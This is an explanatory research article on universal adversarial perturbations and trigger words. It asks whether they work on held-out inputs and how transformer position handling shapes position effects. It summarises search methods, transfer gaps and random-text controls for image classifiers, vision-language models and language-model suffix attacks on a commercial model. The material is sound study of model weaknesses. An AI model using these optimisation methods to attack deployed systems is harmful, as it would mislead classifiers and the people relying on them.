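# Do adversarial perturbations work on new inputs, and why does position matter in transformers?

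## Attacks, new inputs and positions: the background

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input of a machine-learning model that someone has designed to make the model answer wrongly. In the best-known example, faint noise over a photograph of a panda makes no difference to a human eye, and an image classifier labels the picture a gibbon. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, write the perturbation as a difference, r = x′ − x, between the altered input x′ and the original x. The attack works if

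d(x′, x) < ε while ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x),

where d is a measure of distance, ε a small limit on it and ŷ the label that the model predicts.

Attackers search for perturbations by trying changes on a set of inputs, keeping those that work and reporting how often they succeed. We can't tell from this success rate whether a perturbation will work on new inputs, or whether it works mainly because of its position in the input rather than its content. Defenders need to know both, because a filter for particular words doesn't protect against a weakness at a particular position.

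### Forms of perturbation

Attacks on images often change every pixel very slightly. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) limited the change to at most one grey level per pixel, and every model they attacked this way still lost accuracy.

An attacker can also replace one region of the image with an adversarial patch. The patch may look nothing like what it covers, because its area is limited but the strength of the change is not. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists two physical examples that researchers built: printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, and black and white stickers that make a classifier misread a road sign. A vision transformer, a kind of image model, cuts each picture into a grid of squares. Papers call these squares patches too, but "tile" is clearer. An attack called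 Patch-Fool alters individual tiles, and *CaptionFool* (2026) contrasts it with perturbations of the whole image.

In text, the attacker adds tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. A word can't be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can, so text attacks need a different limit, usually on the number of tokens or on how much they may change the meaning. For example, the attacks in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) append ten tokens to the original input.

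The attacker chooses where to place an adversarial patch or string. Noise that covers a whole image has no location to choose, but one can still shift the noise or the image beneath it by a few pixels.

### New inputs and new models

An attacker optimises a perturbation on a set of inputs called the search batch. Held-out inputs come from the same source, but the attacker does not use them to find or choose the perturbation. Input transfer, the subject here, means that the unchanged perturbation also works on held-out inputs to the same model. Model transfer means that the perturbation works on a model other than the one on which the attacker optimised it.

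The field's terminology is confusing because sources use "universal" differently. Wiyatno and colleagues and NIST both reserve "transferability" for success on other models and use "universal" for a single change that works on most inputs. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes universal perturbations as misleading multiple inputs and models, which combines two properties that an experiment has to measure separately.

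Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, call an attack's success on new prompts to the same model intra-model transfer, and its success on another model inter-model transfer. Their inter-model transfer covers both the original prompt and new ones. With a new prompt, both the model and the prompt change, so either could cause the attack to fail.

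An attack that succeeds on the model it was computed for can have almost no effect on another. Bhojanapalli and colleagues computed perturbations on vision transformers and applied them to ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and vice versa. Across four pairs of models, perturbations from the transformers lowered the ResNets' accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, and those from the ResNets lowered the transformers' accuracy by at most 0.6. Each perturbation was computed for a single image, so the result doesn't show whether perturbations work on new inputs. NIST reports that universal image perturbations, by contrast, do carry over from one network architecture to another. Transfer between models and transfer between inputs therefore don't reliably predict each other.

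### Attention and word order

Whether position can have an effect depends on how the model represents order. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, whose values the model learns in training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used vectors of 512 numbers. A vision transformer does the same with image tiles, so a 16-by-16 grid of tiles becomes a sequence of 256 vectors.

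Attention is the step in which tokens affect one another. The model multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, and the formula is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,

with d the length of a query or key vector. Take one token, say the fifth. The model computes the dot product of the fifth query with the key of every token, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by √d, because dot products of long vectors grow large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output for the fifth token is the average of all the value vectors under those weights.

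A weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms. In "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", the query for "bites" is compared with the same three keys, so the scores and the output are the same. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves the general case. Let P be a matrix that shuffles rows. Shuffling the tokens turns Q, K and V into PQ, PK and PV, and the table of scores QKᵀ into PQKᵀPᵀ, which has the same entries with the rows and columns reordered. Softmax works on each row separately, so the weights are reordered in the same way. When the model multiplies them by PV, the inner PᵀP cancels, leaving the old output with its rows shuffled by P. This property is called permutation equivariance. The transformer's feed-forward layers cannot restore the order either, since they apply the same function to every position.

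Language models that write text one token at a time break the symmetry with a causal mask. Vaswani and colleagues set the score between a token and any later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero, so each token's output depends only on itself and the tokens before it. Attention therefore averages over one token at the first position and over the whole input at the last. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proved that masked attention is not permutation equivariant. This makes causal transformers without position encodings possible, and *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) credits Haviv and colleagues with training such models in 2022. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) leaves open whether causal models need explicit encodings.

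Because of the causal mask, an attack string's vectors can contain information from the user's request only if the string comes after the request. Moving the string from one side of the request to the other therefore changes the computation, even in a model without position encodings.

Most designers still encode position explicitly. A learned position embedding is a trained vector for each position number, which the model adds to the token's vector at the input, so the same word has a different input vector in third place than in fortieth. Adding any ten tokens before a sentence therefore changes the input vector of every word in it. Vaswani and colleagues tried both learned vectors and fixed ones built from sines and cosines, and got nearly identical translation results.

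Rotary position encoding rotates each query and each key by an angle that grows with the position number, rather than adding anything to the token's vector. Position therefore affects the product of a query and a key only through the distance between their tokens. Shifting the whole input by ten places leaves those distances unchanged, a property that *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* (2020) derives for relative position encodings in image models. If only the adversarial string moves, its distances to the other tokens change.

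### Two questions about one string

An attacker finds a string that fools a model on 18 of the 20 inputs used to find it when placed at the end of each input. This result does not show whether the string would work on the next 200 inputs, or whether random text of the same length in the same place would have done as well.

The string's success rate on the search batch is 90% (18 of 20 inputs). This overstates how well it works on new inputs, because the attacker picked it out of many for doing well on those same 20. Suppose it works on 120 of the 200 held-out inputs, or 60%. The transfer gap, which is the success rate on the search batch minus the rate on held-out inputs, is then 30 percentage points. If random text works on 110 of the same 200 inputs, or 55%, the string does transfer to new inputs, but its particular tokens account for only five of the 60 percentage points.

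Those numbers are invented, but Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) report measured results in *FlipJev*. They tested Jev, a commercial model that answers fixed questions about a document with probabilities and writes no text. For each of nine text datasets, they searched for a short suffix on ten documents, then appended it unchanged to held-out documents on which Jev had answered correctly and with confidence. The suffixes reversed 114 of 264 decisions (43%, 95% confidence interval 37% to 49%), while a neutral note reversed none.

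Results varied widely around the average, from 10% on news topics and scientific abstracts to 67% on patents. Liu and colleagues call the suffixes universal, but only four of the nine qualify if a universal perturbation has to cause errors on most inputs. Overall, one fixed suffix did better than a new search for each document, which reversed 58 of 180 decisions (32%), although the two searches had different budgets.

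A neutral note is one possible control. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* uses another, closer to the invented example. It compares ten optimised tokens with ten random tokens in the same place, and draws new random tokens at every iteration. Redrawing gives the random tokens more chances to succeed. With enough draws, some random string may work on each input even if no single string works on many, so a high score for this control would not prove that any text in that place works.

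Such comparisons try to separate the effect of a perturbation's position from the effect of its content. The position effect is the part of the success rate that depends on where the perturbation sits, whatever its tokens. If random text at the end of a prompt fools the model about as often as the optimised string does, and both fail in the middle, the attack works because of its position, and the choice of words matters little. The content effect is the part that depends on which tokens or pixels the attacker uses, wherever they sit. A string shows a content effect if it works at the start, in the middle and at the end, while random text works in none of these positions.

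An attack may also succeed only when particular content appears at a particular position, which statisticians call an interaction. The optimised string then works only at the end, and random text fails there. An experimenter who tests one string at one position, without random text for comparison, cannot distinguish an interaction from an effect of content or position alone. The experimenter may then report a position effect as a weakness to certain words, an error called a positional artefact.

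In the Jev experiment, the neutral note reversed none of the 264 decisions, which is evidence against a pure position effect. Liu and colleagues also tested altered versions of their suffixes. Across the nine datasets, none of these reversed more than 4% of the held-out decisions, so most of the effect depended on the exact wording. But all 114 reversals came from suffixes at the end of the document, so we can't tell from them whether the wording's effect depends on its position. Testing this requires moving the string, as *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) does by placing the same tokens before and after the request.

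## One image perturbation tested on unseen images

The suffixes in the Jev experiment had to work on documents not used in the search. Ten years earlier, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) set the same kind of test for images in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They looked for one faint noise pattern that changes a classifier's answer on almost any photograph. Earlier attacks computed a new perturbation for every image, which takes full knowledge of the model and a new optimisation each time. With a universal perturbation, the attacker adds the same numbers to the pixels of each new image.

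Let μ be the distribution of natural images and k̂(x) the label that the classifier gives to image x. A perturbation v is universal if

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ and P(k̂(x + v) ≠ k̂(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ.

The first condition limits the size of v, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured in two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, and they set its limit ξ at 10 on a scale that runs to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and they set its limit at 2,000, about 4% of the norm of an average image. The second condition, with δ = 0.2, requires v to change the label on at least 80% of images. An image that the classifier already got wrong also counts if its label changes.

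The search starts from v = 0 and goes through the search images one at a time. If adding v to an image x already changes its predicted label, the procedure moves on to the next image. Otherwise, it computes the smallest extra change that moves x + v across the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, and adds it to v. If v then exceeds the size limit, the procedure replaces it with the nearest vector within the limit. It repeats passes through the images until v fools more than a fraction 1 − δ of them. This stopping rule uses only the search images, so success on other images must be measured separately.

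### Search rates and held-out rates

The search batch contained 10,000 images, ten per class on average, from the training set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The test used all 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked six convolutional networks, with these fooling rates under the ℓ∞ limit:

| Network | Search images (%) | Held-out images (%) | Transfer gap (points) |
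|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1 | 93.3 | −0.2 |
| VGG-F | 93.8 | 93.7 | 0.1 |
| VGG-16 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 0.2 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 1.4 |

Under the ℓ2 limit, the held-out rates ranged from 82.0% to 90.3%, and the largest gap was 2.4 points, on VGG-19. With samples of this size, two rates can differ by up to about 0.9 points by chance alone, so only GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 in the table show a gap distinguishable from zero.

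In one ℓ2 result, on VGG-F, the perturbation fooled more of the held-out validation images (87.0%) than of the search images (85.9%). This is the opposite of the expected direction, and the difference is larger than chance would explain. It may be because the classifiers had trained on the search images but not on the held-out ones. Classifiers tend to be more confident about images they trained on, which would make those images harder to fool. If so, the comparison slightly understates the transfer gap.

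### How to run a held-out test

The experimenter should split the images before the search begins. Someone who splits them after seeing the results can easily leave out of the test the images on which the perturbation fails.

An attack also has settings, such as the number of passes or the step size. Trying several settings and reporting the best is also a search, so the experimenter should choose them on a third set of images, separate from both the search batch and the final test set. Photo collections often contain several shots of one scene. If one shot is in the search batch and another is in the test set, the test image is hardly new, so the experimenter should remove near-duplicates that fall in different sets.

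The test also needs a comparison with random noise of equal size, because some images change label under almost any disturbance. On CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that random vectors with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changed the label on 10% of the validation images, while the universal perturbation at the same norm changed it on 85%. Both covered the whole image, so the 75-point difference comes from the perturbation's content.

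Suppose a perturbation fools a model on 18 of 20 search images and 110 of 200 held-out images. The rates are 90% and 55%, so the transfer gap is 35 points. The standard error of the held-out rate is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200), or about 3.5 points, and 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 48% to 62%. If we treat the 90% as the exact rate for those 20 images, the 95% interval for the gap is about 28 to 42 points.

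The interval of 48% to 62% includes 50%, so this test can't establish that the perturbation works on most inputs. The same rate on 400 held-out images would give an interval of 50.1% to 59.9%, with its lower end just above 50%.

### Smaller search batches

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also varied the number of images used to find the perturbation. With only 500 images, the perturbation still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images, even though at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had no image in the search. But this rate is far below the 78.9% they reached with 10,000 images, and too low for the perturbation to count as universal.

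Later methods need much less data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, compared several methods with 10,000 and with 500 search images, again on the 50,000 validation images. Their own method is DM-UAP. SPGD is a plain version of the now usual approach, which changes the perturbation step by step to raise the classifier's average loss on small groups of images. SGA improves on it by combining the gradients of several small groups. Two of the five networks show the range of the held-out fooling rates, in per cent:

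| Method | GoogLeNet, 10,000 images | GoogLeNet, 500 images | ResNet-152, 10,000 images | ResNet-152, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure of 2016 | 55.0 | 15.9 | 57.4 | 18.0 |
| SPGD | 86.1 | 55.4 | 90.3 | 18.9 |
| SGA | 88.5 | 68.1 | 92.9 | 43.0 |
| DM-UAP | 93.3 | 88.1 | 92.9 | 83.9 |

With 10,000 search images, SPGD, SGA and DM-UAP are within three points of one another on ResNet-152, but with 500 they are up to 65 points apart. A comparison that uses many search images is therefore a poor guide to which attack would work for an adversary with few. Zhang and colleagues found that adding images stops helping beyond a certain number.

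DM-UAP deliberately makes the search for a perturbation harder. Before each update of the perturbation, it adjusts a temporary copy of the model's weights to lower the loss on the current images, then adjusts the images to lower the loss further. It then updates the perturbation to raise the loss on the adjusted model and images. The permitted adjustments start small and grow over 20 passes through the data. This search should give less advantage to a perturbation that exploits quirks of the 500 images or the exact weights. On VGG-16, DM-UAP took about 1.6 times as much computing time as SGA.

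The headline gain over SGA with 500 images is 12.1 points, but this figure averages the attacked model with four others, so it mixes input transfer with model transfer. On the attacked models alone, the average gain is 14.4 points. Zhang and colleagues give no rates for the search images, so we can't calculate transfer gaps. They also describe no third set for choosing settings, although they tried seven sizes for each kind of adjustment. If they chose settings by the validation results, the published rates are slightly too high, but with 50,000 test images the error should be a few tenths of a point at most.

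The first row of the table is more puzzling, because the 2016 procedure reached 78.9% on GoogLeNet in its original publication but 55.0% here, with the same number of search images and the same limit on pixel changes. Implementation details can evidently affect results as much as the choice of method.

Some attacks use no search images. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, a 2020 survey by Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, calls these attacks data-independent. Several of them disturb the features that a network computes in its intermediate layers, which requires no photographs. In the tests of *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025), one such method, AT-UAP-U, fooled AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on 96.7% of the validation images. Without search images, every test image is held out, and there is no transfer gap to measure. The perturbation's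 success can't come from a resemblance between search images and test images, so the cause has to lie in the classifier.

### Why one pattern works on many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for that cause in the shape of the decision boundary. Each image has a direction in which the boundary is closest. If these directions were unrelated from image to image, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as the random noise that fools a typical image. They estimated the ℓ2 norm of such noise at 20,000, ten times the limit under which their perturbations worked. They concluded that the boundary must run in similar directions near different images.

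To test this on CaffeNet, they computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many validation images, which is perpendicular to the decision boundary where it crosses. They scaled these vectors to length one, made them the columns of a matrix and calculated its singular values, which measure how strongly the columns concentrate along a few common directions. The singular values fell quickly, whereas those of random vectors decline slowly, so a small number of directions accounted for most of the shortest ways across the boundary.

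A random vector of norm 2,000, drawn from the space spanned by the first 100 of these directions, fooled nearly 38% of a new set of images, compared with 10% for random noise from the full space. The shared directions therefore matter even without a search for the best one. But they explain only part of the success, since the full procedure fooled 85%. The experiment covered a single network.

The labels GoogLeNet gives to perturbed images also follow a pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from class i to class j wherever the perturbation made the network label most images of class i as j. The arrows formed separate clusters, and nearly all the arrows in a cluster led to the same label. The researchers had not chosen these dominant labels in advance. They hypothesize that the labels occupy large regions of the space of images, so adding the same perturbation moves many different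 images into the same region.

This geometry also makes the weakness hard to remove. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F for five more epochs on images, about half of which contained one of ten universal perturbations. A new perturbation computed against the retrained network fooled 76.2% of the validation images, down from 93.7%. After a second round of retraining, the rate was 80.0%.

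Cleaning the input is another defence. When Zhang and colleagues passed images attacked with DM-UAP through JPEG compression, the average fooling rate on five networks was 80.1%. With DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove the noise, the average was 39.7%. Purification can change some labels even without an attack, so the perturbation may account for only part of the 39.7%.

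### Shifting the perturbation

A pattern that works on thousands of photographs can't depend on the exact outline of the object in any one of them, but it might still depend on where exactly the pattern sits on the pixel grid. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, using a ResNet-18 that sorts ImageNet pictures into ten broad classes. Their perturbations were targeted, so an attack succeeded only if the model gave one chosen wrong label, such as "bird".

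They computed a separate perturbation for each of 256 test images, then shifted each one by a few pixels over its own image, wrapping pixels that left one edge around to the opposite edge. Beyond a shift of eight pixels, the success rate was 10%, which is chance level with ten classes. Universal perturbations of the same size succeeded less often when shifted over the same 256 images, but stayed clearly above chance. Results without the wrap-around were similar.

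The content of a per-input perturbation therefore works only in one alignment with the picture. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this alignment from the effect of the perturbation's absolute position on the pixel grid, because moving only the perturbation changes both.

Park and colleagues sketch an argument for why universal perturbations should still work when shifted. Let T shift an image by some number of pixels, and let T⁻¹ shift it back. A shifted photograph T(x) is still a natural photograph, so a universal perturbation v should fool the classifier on T(x) + v. Shifting this sum back gives x + T⁻¹(v), the original photograph with a shifted perturbation. If the classifier gives the same label to an image and its shifted copy, it must mislabel this image too, so T⁻¹(v) also fools it on x. Since x and T were arbitrary, every shifted copy of v is universal.

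The argument holds only if shifting an image barely changes the classifier's output. Convolutional networks come close to this because they apply the same filters across the whole image. A vision transformer with learned position embeddings adds a different vector at each position, so the argument may fail for it. Park and colleagues tested only convolutional networks.

They also cut 64 random squares out of each universal perturbation and tested each one separately. The squares that worked best were those where a person can recognise the target class, for example from the outline of a bird's head. Perturbations made for a single input contained no such parts.

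This casts doubt on a 2016 claim by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. They obtained five perturbations for one network by shuffling the order of the search images, and called them diverse because the patterns hardly overlapped pixel by pixel. Park and colleagues question that measure because perturbations for the same target looked alike to them. When they added a penalty for similarity, the same motifs appeared in new arrangements. Two patterns with the same bird's head in different corners would hardly overlap, even though they exploit the same weakness.

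However, universal perturbations contain less of what classifiers learn from than perturbations made for a single input. Park and colleagues trained new networks on perturbed images labeled with the attacker's target, so that the perturbation was the only useful clue. Networks trained on per-input perturbations then classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.2% for those trained on universal perturbations. When each perturbation had to work on 16 images, accuracy was 34.3%. NIST found that universal perturbations transfer between architectures, but in Park and colleagues' study they transferred to other models less often than per-input ones.

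### Vision transformers

Most of these numbers come from convolutional networks, several of them more than ten years old. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, reports that strong per-input attacks reduce the accuracy of vision transformers to nearly zero, as they do with convolutional networks. Results for universal perturbations vary more. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites recent studies in which methods designed for convolutional networks had limited effect on vision transformers.

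*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares models on ImageNet that were first trained on unlabelled images. Among them are two vision transformers of the same size, ViT-B, one trained with MoCo v3 and the other with DINO. Under the single-sample version of a universal attack called GD-UAP, the MoCo v3 model's accuracy was 16.0% and the DINO model's was 64.1%. Under the version that uses no data, the order reversed, with 53.1% for MoCo v3 and 43.5% for DINO.

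A second universal attack, FFF, left both transformers with accuracy above 76% and cut the accuracy of a convolutional ResNet trained with DINO to 16.2%. We can't compare these accuracies with fooling rates. With differences this large between two models of the same architecture, a single figure for "vision transformers" would mean little.

Zhang and colleagues also used vision transformers, but only to compute perturbations, which they then tested on five convolutional networks. The perturbations computed on a ViT-B with DM-UAP fooled these networks on 54.6% of images on average. This shows that the perturbations transfer between models, but not how well they work on new images given to the transformer itself.

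### Several images in one prompt

Some language models now accept several pictures in one prompt, so a perturbed picture can come first, second or last. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who posts altered pictures online and can't control how many other pictures a model will receive with them, or in which order. They optimised two universal perturbations on the model Mantis-CLIP with 17,000 search samples, then added them unchanged to pictures from five benchmarks. The success rate averaged 71.9% on Mantis-CLIP and 75.8% over seven models, against 56.3% for the strongest earlier attacks.

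The benchmarks differ from the search data in both source and content, so this is a harder test than ordinary held-out images. However, any incorrect answer counts as a success, so a model that gets 40% of the questions wrong without an attack would start with a 40% success rate. The perturbations also succeeded more often on another model, Qwen-VL-Chat (79.9%), than on the model they were optimised on. This is unusual, and ordinary mistakes may partly explain it. Testing random noise of equal size would show how much those mistakes contribute.

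Prompts for such models usually number the images, with text such as "image 1:" before each image's tokens. Under the causal mask, these tokens can attend to the number before them, so their vectors can contain information about the image's position. An attacker who optimises a perturbation on an image in the first position may therefore get one that works only after a "1". To discourage this, Ishmam and colleagues add a penalty equal to the attention from the image's tokens to their number, summed over the tokens and averaged over the layers and attention heads. Minimising this penalty favours perturbations that work without information about position.

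On Mantis-CLIP, this constraint raised the success rate on the benchmark Mantis-Eval from 71.9% to 73.4%, or three more questions out of 217. On the other four benchmarks, the gain was between 2.1 and 3.6 points, which is more than sampling error on the three largest. Small differences in this paper need caution, though, because it reports the Mantis-Eval success rate for the attack without another of its constraints as 70.3% in one place and 61.1% in another.

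These gains are also averages, so they could come from a stronger perturbation that depends on position as much as before. When Ishmam and colleagues varied which images they perturbed, the success rate was highest for the first two, a little lower for the last two, and lowest for the first and last. The causal mask could explain why perturbing the first two worked best, since their tokens can affect every later image. It doesn't explain why perturbing the first and last worked less well than perturbing the last two.

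## Trigger words tested on unseen sentences

Universal attacks on text usually add the same few words to every input. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for triggers, which are short token sequences that make a model give a chosen wrong answer when an attacker places them before or after any input. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) also credits Behjati and colleagues, who published a similar attack on text classifiers in 2019.

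The search looks for the trigger a that minimises

E[L(ỹ, f(a; t))], averaged over inputs t from the data.

Here f(a; t) is the model's output for the trigger joined to the input, and L is the loss for the wrong label ỹ. A low loss means the model gives ỹ a high probability. Because the loss is averaged over sentences, a word that works very well on one sentence but badly on the others scores poorly.

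An image attack can follow the gradient in small steps, but a text attack has to replace whole words. Wallace and colleagues therefore use word embeddings to choose replacements. For each trigger word, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the word's embedding e, averaged over a batch of inputs. The dot product of (e′ − e) with this gradient estimates how much the loss would change if a word with embedding e′ replaced the trigger word. The estimate is rough because it assumes the loss changes linearly between the two embeddings, so they run the model on the best candidates and keep those with the lowest loss. They repeat this on further batches.

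They found the classifier triggers on each dataset's development set and tested them on its test set, so the results are for held-out inputs.

### Film reviews and sentence pairs

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Wallace and colleagues attacked a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence word by word in both directions. Adding three words to the front of each positive review lowered the network's accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. A different three words lowered its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. For positive reviews, adding one word reduced accuracy to 46%, and adding ten reduced it to 13%.

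Wallace and colleagues barred words on a list of sentiment terms from their triggers, because a review that opens with an insult really is more negative. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) allowed such words in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, and repeating one plainly negative word three times cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 37.8%. They scored their attacks on the development set, so their figures are weak evidence about whether the attacks transfer to new inputs. They also retrained the classifier on sentences containing triggers, which raised its accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%.

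The second task was natural language inference on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Given a premise such as "A man is playing a guitar", the model labels a second sentence, the hypothesis, as entailment if it follows from the premise ("A man is making music"), contradiction if it contradicts the premise ("The man is asleep") or neutral if it does neither ("The man is famous").

Wallace and colleagues placed a single word before the hypothesis. They searched with two models, ESIM, which is recurrent, and DA, which combines attention with simple feed-forward networks. They then tested the words on a third, a version of DA with word vectors from a recurrent network called ELMo. None of the three is a transformer. With the five best words for each label, the results across the models were:

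| Correct label | Accuracy without trigger (%) | Accuracy with one word (%) | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5–90.9 | 0.0–1.5 | 88.7–90.3 |
| Neutral | 79.7–84.6 | 0.5–28.9 | 63.7–80.9 |
| Contradiction | 84.8–86.3 | 60.7–80.4 | 8.0–19.4 |

Wallace and colleagues suspect that contradiction pairs are harder to attack with trigger words because the models tend to answer "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. One fixed word can't increase the overlap with every premise, so the attack can't exploit this tendency.

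Another possible reason is that adding an unsupported claim to a hypothesis that follows from the premise means the whole no longer follows, while adding a claim to a hypothesis that contradicts the premise doesn't remove the contradiction. The most effective trigger for entailment pairs was a negative pronoun, and a true sentence with a negative pronoun in front is arguably no longer true. Wallace and colleagues don't describe any filter for such changes in meaning in the inference task. Some of the "errors" on entailment pairs may therefore be reasonable answers to a changed sentence, which makes the contradiction pairs a cleaner test.

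### The transfer gap and random words

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, wanted triggers that read like ordinary English. For comparison, they also reran the method of Wallace and colleagues with longer triggers and reported accuracy on both the search sentences and the held-out ones. As a control, they generated 256 random word sequences and kept the one that lowered accuracy most. With five words, the accuracies in per cent were:

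| Inputs | No trigger | Best random words | Trigger, search sentences | Trigger, held-out sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.0 | 47.2 | 12.4 | 10.7 |
| Negative reviews | 82.6 | 23.9 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Entailment | 89.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Neutral | 86.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Contradiction | 79.8 | 53.4 | 13.2 | 13.4 |

The trigger columns differ by less than two points in every row, so there is practically no transfer gap. Each search used hundreds or thousands of sentences to choose only five words, which leaves little room to fit the quirks of individual sentences.

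Comparing the triggers with random words shows how much of each drop depends on the optimised content. On entailment pairs, the best random sequence did as well as the optimised trigger, so the fall to zero is weak evidence that the optimised words have any special property. On contradiction pairs, the trigger lowered accuracy to 13.4%, 40 points further than random words did, which also shows that these pairs seem robust only when the attacker is limited to one word.

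### Associations between words and labels

Wallace and colleagues attribute the inference triggers to the training data. Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018 that some words in SNLI's hypotheses are much more common under one label than under the others. A classifier can lower its training loss by learning these associations, even though they don't involve the premise.

The statistic used to find such words is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

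PMI(word, class) = log [p(word, class) / (p(word) · p(class))].

The pointwise mutual information between a word and a label is zero if the two are independent and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, and a certain word appears in 1,000 hypotheses, of which 900 are contradictions. Dividing 0.9 by one third gives 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is the pointwise mutual information, about 1.

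A word that appears only three times, each time in a contradiction, would score even higher by luck. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues add 100 to every count. The rare word then has counts of 103, 100 and 100 for the three labels, so its PMI is close to zero.

They ranked all the words in SNLI's hypotheses by PMI and checked where the trigger words fell. The ten words that pushed predictions toward contradiction all ranked above the 97th percentile, and the negative pronoun ranked first. Eight of the ten words for neutral ranked above the 98th percentile. For entailment, only five of the ten ranked above the 95th percentile, and two were below the 31st. The match between trigger words and high-PMI words is therefore weakest for entailment, the label that triggers rarely produced.

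They also tried the reverse, placing words with high PMI for contradiction before entailment hypotheses without any search. Three such words lowered DA's accuracy to between 1.5% and 3.8%. Song and colleagues got similar results with random sequences of three words or more, so this test would be more convincing with random single words as a control.

PMI counts a word wherever it appears in the hypothesis, so it measures the word's association with a label regardless of position. The basic form of DA also ignores word order when comparing words, so the trigger would work equally well anywhere in the hypothesis. The effect therefore depends on the word itself, and it transfers to held-out sentences because they come from the same collection as the training data. The classifier has learned to associate the word with a label, and it applies that association to any sentence containing the word.

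If so, an attacker shouldn't need real sentences for the search. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) tested this on another LSTM in *MINIMAL*. They started from a repeated filler word and changed the text until the classifier assigned it to one class with high confidence, then searched for triggers on about 300 of these artificial texts. The resulting trigger lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, as did a trigger found on real reviews. On negative reviews, accuracy was 8.1% with the trigger from artificial texts and 7.9% with the one from real reviews.

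Similarity between the search and test inputs can't explain this success, just as it can't for the data-independent image attacks. But the triggers for positive reviews contain openly negative adjectives despite a filter, so part of the drop comes from a real change in the text's sentiment.

Similar collections can also share associations. Song and colleagues found triggers on an LSTM trained on SST and applied them to an LSTM trained on IMDB, another collection of film reviews. Accuracy fell by 29 points on positive reviews and 18 on negative ones. But associations specific to one task can't explain every case. Liu and colleagues applied each of their Jev suffixes to the eight other datasets, all with different questions. The suffixes reversed 18% of decisions on average.

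### Reading comprehension

Reading-comprehension models answer a question by selecting a span of words from a passage. Wallace and colleagues attacked BiDAF, a recurrent model, on SQuAD, a collection of such questions. For each type of question, they chose a false answer and searched for words to put around it, so that BiDAF would select the false answer when this trigger was added to a passage. SQuAD's test set is not public, so they searched on 2,000 examples held out of training and tested on the development set. An attack succeeded only if the model returned exactly the false answer.

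As a baseline, they inserted the false answer without the surrounding words. They also shuffled the surrounding words ten times and moved the whole trigger to the end of the passage. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Question | Number | False answer alone, front | Trigger, front | Trigger shuffled, front | Trigger, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 37.4 |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8 | 34.4 | 27.8 | 13.5 |
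| When | 713 | 28.6 | 39.4 | 21.2 | 13.9 |
| Where | 478 | 16.9 | 42.9 | 34.8 | 31.6 |

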